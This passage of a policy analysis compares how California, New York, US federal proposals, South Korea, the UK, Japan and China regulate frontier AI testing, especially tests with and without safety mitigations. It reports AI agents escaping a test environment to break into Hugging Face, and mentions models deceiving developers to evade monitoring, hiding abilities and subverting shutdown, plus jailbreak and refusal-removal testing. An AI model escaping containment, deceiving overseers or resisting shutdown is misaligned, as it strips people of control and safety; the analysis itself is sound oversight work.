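Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of "any assessment" they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Staff may use a model for weeks before its release, sometimes with fewer mitigations than the released version will have. The state could therefore learn from these summaries about a less protected version that is not covered in the transparency report.

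The word "any" covers every assessment the company makes, but a company that makes none has nothing to send. The framework partly fills this gap because it must describe how the company assesses and manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight.

SB 53 doesn't make clear whether running a safety test counts as internal use. If it does, a company that assessed the danger of testing an unmitigated model with network access would have to summarise that assessment for the state. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of this kind. A company could argue that "use" means ordinary work, such as writing code, and that testing is part of development. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions both development and use, which suggests the two are different.

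The internal-use summaries are confidential. The Office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and California's public records law doesn't apply to them. SB 53 lets the Office and the attorney general pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to other agencies, but that permission doesn't cover the summaries. SB 53 also gives the Office no explicit power to ask for the test results behind a summary.

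### What the ban on misleading statements adds

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban should also cover blog posts, interviews and testimony, because it isn't limited to the documents the law requires.

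This restricts how the developer in the example could describe its results. If it announced that the model couldn't help anyone make a chemical weapon, the 72% result would show the statement to be false. It could truthfully say that the model refused 88% of dangerous requests, but it would be misleading to offer that figure as evidence that stolen weights would be harmless.

A developer is harder to punish for leaving out its pre-mitigation result, because the ban on misleading statements doesn't cover saying nothing. The attorney general could argue that a summary is misleading if it includes the reassuring post-mitigation result but omits the alarming pre-mitigation one. That argument would be strong if the developer had described the summary as complete, and weaker if it had made clear that the results applied only to the finished product.

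The ban doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that had tested only its mitigated model might honestly believe that the model lacked dangerous abilities. The attorney general could accept the company's good faith and still argue that no reasonable developer would infer a lack of ability from a model's repeated refusals to answer. This risk gives companies some reason to test without mitigations before they make claims about ability, though they can also avoid it by making narrower claims.

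The attorney general has to find out about the hidden result before proving that a statement was false. SB 53's whistleblower rules may help. They protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law and report it to the attorney general. The company therefore could not lawfully retaliate against a member of the testing team who knew about the 72% and reported a misleading summary. The rules protect only employees, so they wouldn't help an outside evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement.

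The ban applies to every frontier developer, but SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large ones. A smaller developer that made the same false claim would not be fined under SB 53, though it might be under other laws.

### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations over the RAISE Act by proposing to replace it with a near-copy of SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators accepted the Californian text as a base and won a few stronger provisions. The amendment reached the legislature on 6 January 2026 and passed its second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

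The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the version of June 2025 and put a new text in its place:

| Provision | June 2025 | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Cheaper models distilled from frontier models | Covered above $5 million in computing cost | No separate coverage |
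| Testing procedure | Had to address misuse and modification of the model | Developer describes how it assesses its own thresholds |
| Test records | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | No general duty to keep them |
| Release | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Misleading omissions | Banned if the developer made them knowingly | Not mentioned |
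| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

*New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the core transparency requirements as "largely intact" after the amendment. That understates how much the testing rules changed. The amendment removed both the duty to keep test records and the prescribed testing procedure, which had come close to requiring elicitation.

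The ban on releasing dangerous models gave companies another reason to test. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes the ban as applying when the developer determines that the risk is unreasonable. Under the amended Act, a developer can release the model whatever the assessment shows, as long as it publishes the summaries and follows its own framework.

The change in who has to comply is harder to judge. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the original test added up a company's computing costs across all its frontier models. The revenue test that replaced it exempts a heavily funded company with little revenue from the main duties. But smaller frontier developers now have to publish the basic transparency report and report serious incidents.

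Some other changes made the Act stricter. The threshold for mass casualties fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to just over 50. The original ban on misleading statements applied only when a developer made them knowingly, according to *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The new ban drops that condition but, like SB 53, exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Large developers must now also send the state summaries of risk from internal use.

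New York's law also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's only requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" them. Morrison Foerster nonetheless calls the frameworks required by the two laws identical. In New York, a company that mentioned only "appropriate evaluations" would have difficulty calling that a detailed description, and it might have to explain whether it removes mitigations before testing. The requirement for detail doesn't extend to the transparency report, so a developer with a very detailed framework could still publish a report with no scores.

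A large developer in New York can't set its own schedule for internal-use summaries without the state's agreement. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But New York's Act, as Morrison Foerster notes, has no whistleblower protections, so the state is less likely to hear from an employee who knows a summary is misleading.

### Whether New York's new office could demand both results

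The amendment creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to administer the Act. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with their ownership and contact details, and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can adopt "rules and regulations to implement the provisions of this article". It may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides that they would promote safety and transparency. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power over what developers report about their tests.

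The New York office could use this power in several ways, some easier to defend in court than others.

1. **Define a detailed description.** A rule could require every framework to specify whether the developer tests models with mitigations, without them or both. This would only clarify a duty that the Act already contains.
2. **Require more information about existing tests.** A rule could require the transparency report to identify each version tested, list the active mitigations and give the scores. A developer that had tested only one version would have to admit it. This would be an additional publication requirement, which the Act expressly mentions.
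3. **Require both tests.** A rule could make a developer create a helpful-only version if it has none, test it and report the result alongside a test of the finished product. This is the standard that Bowen and colleagues proposed.

The third rule would be the most vulnerable to a legal challenge, because the Act refers to requirements to report or publish information, and a duty to create and test a new version of a model goes further. A company could also point out that the Act's examples include providing information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office, but not test results. The office could answer that the examples follow the words "including but not limited to", and that it can't provide meaningful transparency about risk if developers never produce the evidence.

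The office may "consider" additional requirements. This seems to let it impose them, since the sentence would otherwise achieve almost nothing, and Morrison Foerster reads it that way. A company might still argue that the word "consider" doesn't authorise the office to impose requirements.

The office could therefore probably demand evaluation results from before and after mitigation if a developer already has both. It is much less certain that the office could force a developer to produce a missing result. A rule requiring a company to state publicly if it had never tested its model without mitigations might achieve much the same in practice.

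The Act exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from New York's public records law, but not other test results that the office might request in confidence. Developers would probably object to handing over sensitive results unless another exemption, such as one for trade secrets, clearly applied.

### Enforcement in California in 2026

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began preparing to enforce the state's new AI laws before SB 53 took effect. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (November 2025) reported that Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

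In September 2026, California Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and it served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. The office also said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws.

On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The claims reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* are public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, not a breach of SB 53's reporting duties. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every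 major lab has identified. It said it had worked openly to understand the incidents and engaged constructively with the attorney general.

The older laws offer stronger remedies than SB 53. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 provides only for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation and leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place.

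SB 53's incident rules might not have covered the break-in. A critical safety incident generally involves death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's evaluation tested hacking rather than deception, so it is arguable whether the exception for evaluations applies. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act had broader lists of incidents.

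The ban on misleading statements could fit the allegations more closely. OpenAI's assurances about its controls could also have violated SB 53 if they concerned the management of catastrophic risk and were misleading and unreasonable. The attorney general would have to prove each point, and no court has yet tested his allegations.

The lawsuit also affects the argument for pre-mitigation testing. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta blames the break-in on OpenAI's decision to "test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment". OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' mitigations for that test. A ruling against the company for poor containment and monitoring would encourage others to run these tests more safely, but one that treated removing refusals as negligent in itself could discourage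 companies from running them, and SB 53 wouldn't require them to continue.

Bonta's investigation also shows how hard it can be to obtain evidence that a law doesn't require companies to submit. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which cites CyberScoop. If the accusation is accurate, an attorney general who suspected that a transparency report had left out a bad pre-mitigation result might face a long dispute before seeing that result.

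From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, with company names and other identifying details removed. California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. Neither duty includes reviewing how companies test their models or whether their published summaries match the results.

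## Reporting test results to national governments

Governments can avoid disputes like the one over Bonta's subpoenas by requiring developers to routinely file their test results in confidence, as signatories of the EU's Code do with the AI Office. The United States imposed such a duty for about a year, until January 2025, and South Korea imposes one now. Members of Congress have proposed new federal duties, but the most developed bill would also override the frontier AI laws of California and New York.

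### How confidential reporting works

Most laws base the duty to report on how much computing power was used to train a model, because the company knows that figure before testing and mitigations don't change it. Basing the duty on dangerous abilities is more precise, but whether it applies can then depend on which version of the model is tested. With mitigations in place, a model that refuses every question about weapons may seem too weak for the duty to apply.

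The law must also specify what the company files. Officials can use a notice that training has begun to identify which companies to watch. A summary of risks gives them the company's conclusions, but they need the full results and methods to check whether those conclusions are right.

Officials need the power to act on the test results they receive. An agency that can only receive reports might learn that a model is dangerous and be unable to do anything about it. Some agencies can also ask further questions, run their own tests or block a release.

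The main argument for keeping the reports confidential is that a developer can describe a successful jailbreak in full without handing it to attackers. But the public then depends on the agency having enough skilled staff to find errors in the reports. The reports could also leak. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of a June 2026 executive order, warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

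### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". These were large, general models that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception.

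The definition covered a model even if its developer had added technical measures to keep users from its dangerous abilities. It also covered a model that someone could easily modify to reach a dangerous level of performance, which would include one whose refusals a user could remove with a little fine-tuning. A company therefore couldn't escape the definition by showing that its product refused dangerous requests. SB 53 contains no such statement.

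The definition mattered less in practice than it might have, because a company could tell whether it had to report without assessing what its model could do, with or without mitigations. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order applied the reporting duty to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

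The order required companies to report on their training activities and on who held the model weights, including how they protected the training and the weights. Companies also had to report how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers act as adversaries to find flaws, and describe the measures they had taken in response, such as mitigations that improved the model's performance on those tests.

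This example suggests that a company would test a model, add mitigations and test it again. Reporting both sets of results would have given the government something close to the comparison that Bowen and colleagues later proposed. But the order didn't require the second test, so a company could report one set of results and a list of mitigations, leaving officials to guess how much the mitigations had achieved.

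The order also did not clearly require the first test to be on an unmitigated model. Its definition of red-teaming covered harmful outputs and the risk of misuse, which testers can look for in a finished product or a helpful-only version. The definition of a dual-use model determined which models a company had to report on, but the order left the choice of which version to test to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for measurement and technical standards.

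Until NIST issued that guidance, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had conducted on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. Because the duty covered "any" testing, a company that had tested a model both before and after mitigation had to report both sets of results, while a company that had run no such tests had none to report. As with the records required by SB 1047, a company that tested more carefully would have had more alarming results on file.

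### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about industries important to national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security first used this power for a pilot survey of developers. On 9 September 2024 it proposed making the reporting regular, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024).

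The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), had two stages. Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would also report quarterly. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes the same two-stage process.

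The questions could cover red-team test results and the mitigations a company had adopted in response, which the executive order described in nearly the same words. They could also cover other information about a model's safety and reliability. The bureau could therefore have asked which version a company had tested, which mitigations were active and how hard the testers had tried to get around them. A company that had tested only its finished product would have had to tell the bureau.

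Unlike a fixed form, the bureau's questions could have changed as testing methods improved, without a legislative amendment. The bureau could also have asked every company the same questions, which would have made the answers easier to compare than the summaries that companies write under SB 53.

But the questionnaire would have collected only information that companies already had. The proposed rule didn't require them to create a helpful-only version or run a particular test, and it gave the bureau no power to delay a release. The public wouldn't have seen the answers either, because the Defense Production Act restricts disclosure of information that companies submit in confidence.

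The department had not adopted the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. After that, federal law no longer required developers to routinely report red-team results.

### A federal testing programme

In September 2025, U.S. senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the government run the tests itself. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and has experience with classified research.

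Every developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part. The department could request the system's code, training data, weights and other technical details. With the weights, it could fine-tune a model to stop refusing requests and measure the underlying ability without relying on the company's own test. It could also ask for the software the company uses to run the model, which it would need to test the filters on the finished product.

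S. 2938 is unusually specific about testing robustness. The department's tests would have to "match or exceed anticipated real-world AI jailbreaking techniques", and its red teams would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated attackers. But the bill doesn't explicitly require a test with mitigations removed, so the department might never measure what someone who stole the weights could do. The department could run such a test because it would have access to the weights, and it would have a reason to, because it must estimate the likelihood of "weaponization" by foreign adversaries.

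The tests would also cover misalignment. The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" includes a model hiding its true abilities, subverting a shutdown mechanism or operating beyond the scope its designers intended.

A company could not deploy a system unless it was participating in the programme and supplying what the department requested. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million per day. The bill doesn't set a pass mark, so a company that cooperated fully could release a model that had failed every test. It might also be able to release the model before testing had finished, because the bill doesn't define what it means to participate.

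The department would give the developer its results in a formal report on the risks and safety measures it had evaluated. Within 360 days of the bill's enactment, Congress would receive a plan for permanent federal oversight that included a summary of test outcomes, and it would receive updates every year. The bill does not require the department to publish either document, and the testing would be classified. Outside experts could take part only in classified assessments, and only "to the extent feasible".

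The classified tests under S. 2938 would give Congress much better evidence than it has now. The public would learn much less from them than from the summaries published under California's SB 53, but those summaries would continue because S. 2938 has no clause overriding state law.

The department would collect the weights of every leading American model and have skilled red teams attack the models, but the bill sets no specific rules for storing the weights or containing the models during tests. The incidents of 2026 make this omission look more serious than it did when the senators wrote the bill. The bill does require the department to recommend containment protocols based on its results, but these would come after much of the testing.

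A draft bill from the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, has a title with nearly the same section headings as S. 2938, including one for an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program". The draft is much broader than S. 2938, with separate titles on subjects such as children's safety online.

### Voluntary access in 2026

The Trump administration returned to the subject in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which focuses on cybersecurity. The order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

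CIO Dive attributes the policy change to the debut of Anthropic's Mythos, which forced the White House to consider a larger role in evaluating new models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the "course correction" but said it couldn't make up for the years the administration had spent dismantling cybersecurity protections.

Early access could produce better evidence than a written report, since officials could run tests the company had not thought of. But participation is voluntary, so a company can decline or negotiate over what it provides, whereas Biden's order required companies to report their red-team results. The Congressional Research Service points to possible gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow or if the review is too short. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their red-team results.

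### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have required developers to disclose which risks they had assessed before a release, the results, and the steps they took in response. Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft between committees and introduced its rules on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July.

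That was two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Representative Erin Houchin connected the bill to the escape in a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases. But much of the bill comes from the June draft, so the incident is better seen as an argument for passing it than as the reason for writing it.

The U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles SB 53 in many places. It has the same computing threshold, nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, and similar duties to publish a framework and a transparency report.

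Like SB 53, the bill treats a model's capabilities and its mitigations separately but doesn't require a test of each. The framework must cover how the developer assesses whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the developer uses third parties to assess "the effectiveness of such mitigation". The list omits, apparently by oversight, the step that SB 53 includes between these two, in which the developer applies mitigations based on its assessments.

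The bill would still give the federal government several things that California lacks:

- **Unredacted reports.** If a developer redacts a published document, it must send the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Officials would see anything the company had blacked out, but not results it had left out of the document altogether.
- **Minimum standards for frameworks.** The Under Secretary must issue rules on what frameworks have to contain. These rules could plausibly require every framework to provide for tests with and without mitigations, since they must address how developers assess capabilities and review mitigations. A developer would then have to run both tests, because the bill makes it comply with its own framework.
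- **Access to the evidence behind outside reviews.** The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, and the Under Secretary could see its full reports and supporting materials on request. Supporting materials might well include raw test results.

Companies would also file confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. State attorneys general who opted in would also receive them. This would help Bonta, whose office could get such summaries only through a federal scheme because SB 53 gives it no clear right to them.

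The bill's coverage depends partly on spending, so it could reach some of the heavily funded start-ups that SB 53 mostly exempts. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Smaller frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports too, but the reports need only cover assessments made under a framework. Smaller developers don't have to write a framework, so they might have no risk assessments to include.

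The bill's ban on false statements is weaker than the one in California's SB 53. It covers only statements that a developer knowingly makes in its transparency report, while SB 53 also covers statements outside the required documents. A company that exaggerated the strength of its mitigations in a blog post would not violate this part of the bill.

The most important new power, in section 8, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model after finding that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover development and internal use as well as deployment, and its terms could depend on whether specified mitigations were in place. So the Secretary could let a company keep selling the version of a model with mitigations while banning any use of the version without them. In principle, an order could also require live monitoring during tests without mitigations,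 if those tests posed a sufficiently serious and immediate risk.

Such an order would expire after 45 days if provisional and 90 days if final, and could be renewed only on a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The maximum civil penalty would be $10 million per violation per day. To write a good order, the Secretary would need to know how the model behaved with and without each mitigation, but the bill itself doesn't guarantee that anyone will have tested this.

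Under the bill, the government would also learn of incidents sooner, because developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe one has occurred. Loss of control of a model counts even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified. The exception for behaviour that testers set out to elicit applies only to deception.

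The two bills differ most in who runs the tests:

| | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | Department of Energy | Developer, with outside review |
| Test without mitigations | Not explicit, but access to weights makes it possible | Not explicit, but federal rules might require it |
| Test under attack | Required | Not explicit |
| What the government receives | Code, data and weights on request, and its own test results | Full text of redacted reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports and verifiers' findings |
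| What the public receives | Nothing required | Framework, transparency report and redacted reviews |
| Power to stop a model | Only if the developer doesn't participate | If the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| State frontier laws | Left in place | Overridden |

S. 2938 would produce better evidence, while the FRONTIER Act would do more to make evidence public and let officials act on it. The two could work together if the Commerce Department used the Energy Department's results when deciding on its orders, although neither text provides for this.

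In September, Senate negotiators were working on another approach that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care could encourage testing without mitigations, as SB 1047's standard of reasonable care might have. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

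### Which state laws would survive

Pre-emption means that a federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Under the US Constitution, Congress can pre-empt state law by statute, but the president can't do so alone. In December 2025, Trump tried to discourage state regulation by other means. He ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states with AI laws that the department considered onerous. By June the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast.

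Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office says in its summary that the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, although the word "new" could be read to exempt existing laws.

If the clause worked as intended, it would replace California's and New York's transparency reports with the federal version. It would probably also stop New York's new office from making rules that require results from before and after mitigation. Laws that apply to businesses in general would stay in force, so states could still bring lawsuits like California's against OpenAI.

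The June draft had a broader but temporary clause. It would have put a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models, but left states free to regulate how people use them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the clause could also pre-empt the three states' frontier laws. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) described pre-emption as the provision drawing the most opposition.

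Supporters reasonably argue that several nearly identical reports for different states would add cost without adding much information. Losing the state laws would also be only a modest loss for anyone who wants both results disclosed, because none of the California or New York duties requires both tests. The larger loss would be that state legislatures could not require the missing test later, since section 9 would allow only Congress and the Under Secretary to impose such a duty.

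Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December, according to Saxena. Then Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan began reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

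A rule that preserves stricter state laws would remove much of the objection to pre-emption, but courts would have to decide what "stricter" means. If a state required a test on a helpful-only model but no outside review, and federal law required the review but not the test, neither law would be stricter in every respect. Congress could avoid this problem by writing the rule to compare individual duties instead of whole statutes.

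None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea already requires developers to report to a national ministry. Article 32 of its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, sets out the duties for the most powerful systems. A government decree sets the computing threshold at 10^26 operations, as in California and New York. Under the decree, a system must also use the most advanced technology and pose risks that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights on a wide scale.

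Under the last condition, whether a developer is covered could depend on whether its model is assessed before or after mitigation. A developer might argue that its model's refusals and filters keep the risk below that level. Biden's order explicitly ruled out a similar argument, but Article 32 has no equivalent wording.

A covered developer must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must submit the results of both to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Article 32 doesn't specify which version to test. Since the duty covers the whole life cycle, a developer that assessed only the finished product would have trouble showing that it had complied. But it could assess the earlier stages on paper, as it could under SB 53.

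The Korean ministry has the authority to settle this, because the Act lets it specify how developers must carry out their duties and what they must submit. It could require a score from a helpful-only version of the model, a compliance rate and a robustness test without new legislation. Its legal basis is firmer than that of New York's office, because the Korean power covers the assessment as well as the report.

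If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents, inspect a company's premises and order the company to stop or correct the violation. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The sum is trivial for a frontier developer, so the ministry's influence depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with it. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative, whose tasks include submitting the results. The Act does not require the ministry to publish the results.

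### The United Kingdom and Japan

The United Kingdom has no law that requires frontier developers to evaluate their models or report the results. In July 2024 the government said it would seek legislation covering companies that develop the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the autumn of 2026. AISI instead tests models by agreement with the companies. These agreements have given it access that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act guarantees to any government. For example, it has tested models with the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off. A company could withdraw this access without breaking the law.

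Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, calls for companies to cooperate with government policy but carries no penalties. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved, but it can't use the Act to make developers test their models, with or without mitigations. Japan also led the G7 talks that produced the Hiroshima reporting framework, under which companies can voluntarily publish descriptions of their testing.

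## Testing the finished service in China and under the EU's high-risk rules

China involves its officials earlier than Japan or the United Kingdom does. A company must assess a chatbot before offering it to the Chinese public, and in practice the regulator also tests it before launch. A national standard sets numerical pass marks, which none of the American or European laws covered so far do. But the tests measure the answers users will get, so a model with dangerous abilities can pass as easily as a harmless one. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems also focus on the finished product, because they require a system to be safe enough for its intended purpose.

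### From security assessment to filing

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment, and its provider must file the algorithm with the authorities.

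That phrase covers all typical public chatbots and image generators, according to Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. It describes roughly these steps:

1. The company completes an algorithm registration that dates from 2022 and is largely a formality.
2. For a public-facing generative service, it then makes a second, much more demanding filing. This includes its security self-assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it used in its tests.
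3. It creates test accounts for the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC or a contractor tests the model.
4. If the results don't satisfy the CAC, the company fine-tunes the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that lawyers have observed many companies merely registering their assessments, while Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The interviews support Sheehan's view. A company can't formally fail, but it can get stuck in repeated testing and fine-tuning. The CAC therefore has a power over launches that the EU's Code doesn't give the AI Office. The lawyers also told Bit Wise that the procedure kept changing, so some of these details may be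 out of date.

By August 2024, 190 models had completed the filing, according to CAC figures reported by Bit Wise. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, also citing the CAC, gives a total of 988 services by 30 June 2026. Another 598 applications had completed a separate registration for products that use a model filed by someone else. According to Digital Policy Alert, local offices handle these registrations when the product uses the model through an API. Such a product can have its own instructions and filters, so the filed model's test results may not apply to it.

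The Interim Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese developer could therefore let its staff use an unmitigated model for months without assessing it under these rules. California's SB 53, by contrast, covers internal use.

### The test in the national standard

In 2024, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, first set out the assessment in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). In 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued its successor, the national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025.

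Both documents list the same 31 types of unsafe content. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, terrorism and pornography, and nine are forms of discrimination. The rest are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, violations of individual rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

The provider builds three banks of questions, updates them at least monthly and tests the model on random samples from each:

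| Test | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions covering at least the 17 political and discrimination risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
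| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnicity, gender and health | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

TC260-003 has the same figures, except that it requires separate samples of 1,000 for keyword checks and for checks by a classifier.

A model can therefore pass after giving 100 unsafe answers out of 1,000, or after answering 15 of the 300 questions it should have refused. A model that would refuse only 93% of all such questions would still, by chance, reach 95% in a sample of 300 about one time in ten.

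Providers write the test questions themselves, which makes the test easier to pass. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. It doesn't require the final assessment to use different questions, so a model may score well partly because it was trained on the same ones.

The standard doesn't set a pass mark for jailbreaks either. Providers must monitor what users type for injection and adversarial attacks, but an assessor checks this by looking for policies, detection methods and logs.

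### How binding the numbers are

The "T" in GB/T marks a voluntary standard, and the catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* lists the standard as "recommended". Only the 90% pass rate for content appears among the standard's main requirements. The two refusal rates, which were in the main text of TC260-003, are now in an appendix labelled "for reference".

The numbers probably matter more in practice than these labels suggest. A stated purpose of the 2025 standard is to support filing and registration, and under TC260-003 providers were to submit an assessment report based on its methods when they filed. A provider that ignored the standard would have to convince the CAC some other way.

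Under TC260-003, the report had to give a separate result and supporting evidence for each provision. A provider that didn't meet a provision could explain how another measure achieved the same effect. If the provider did the assessment itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for the assessment and for its legality had to sign the report.

It is less certain how strictly the authorities apply all this. A note to the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

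### Two models that pass alike

An invented example shows what the test can miss. Two companies file chatbots with identical results in the assessment. Someone then makes a helpful-only version of each model and asks it 100 questions about producing chemical weapons:

| | Model A | Model B |
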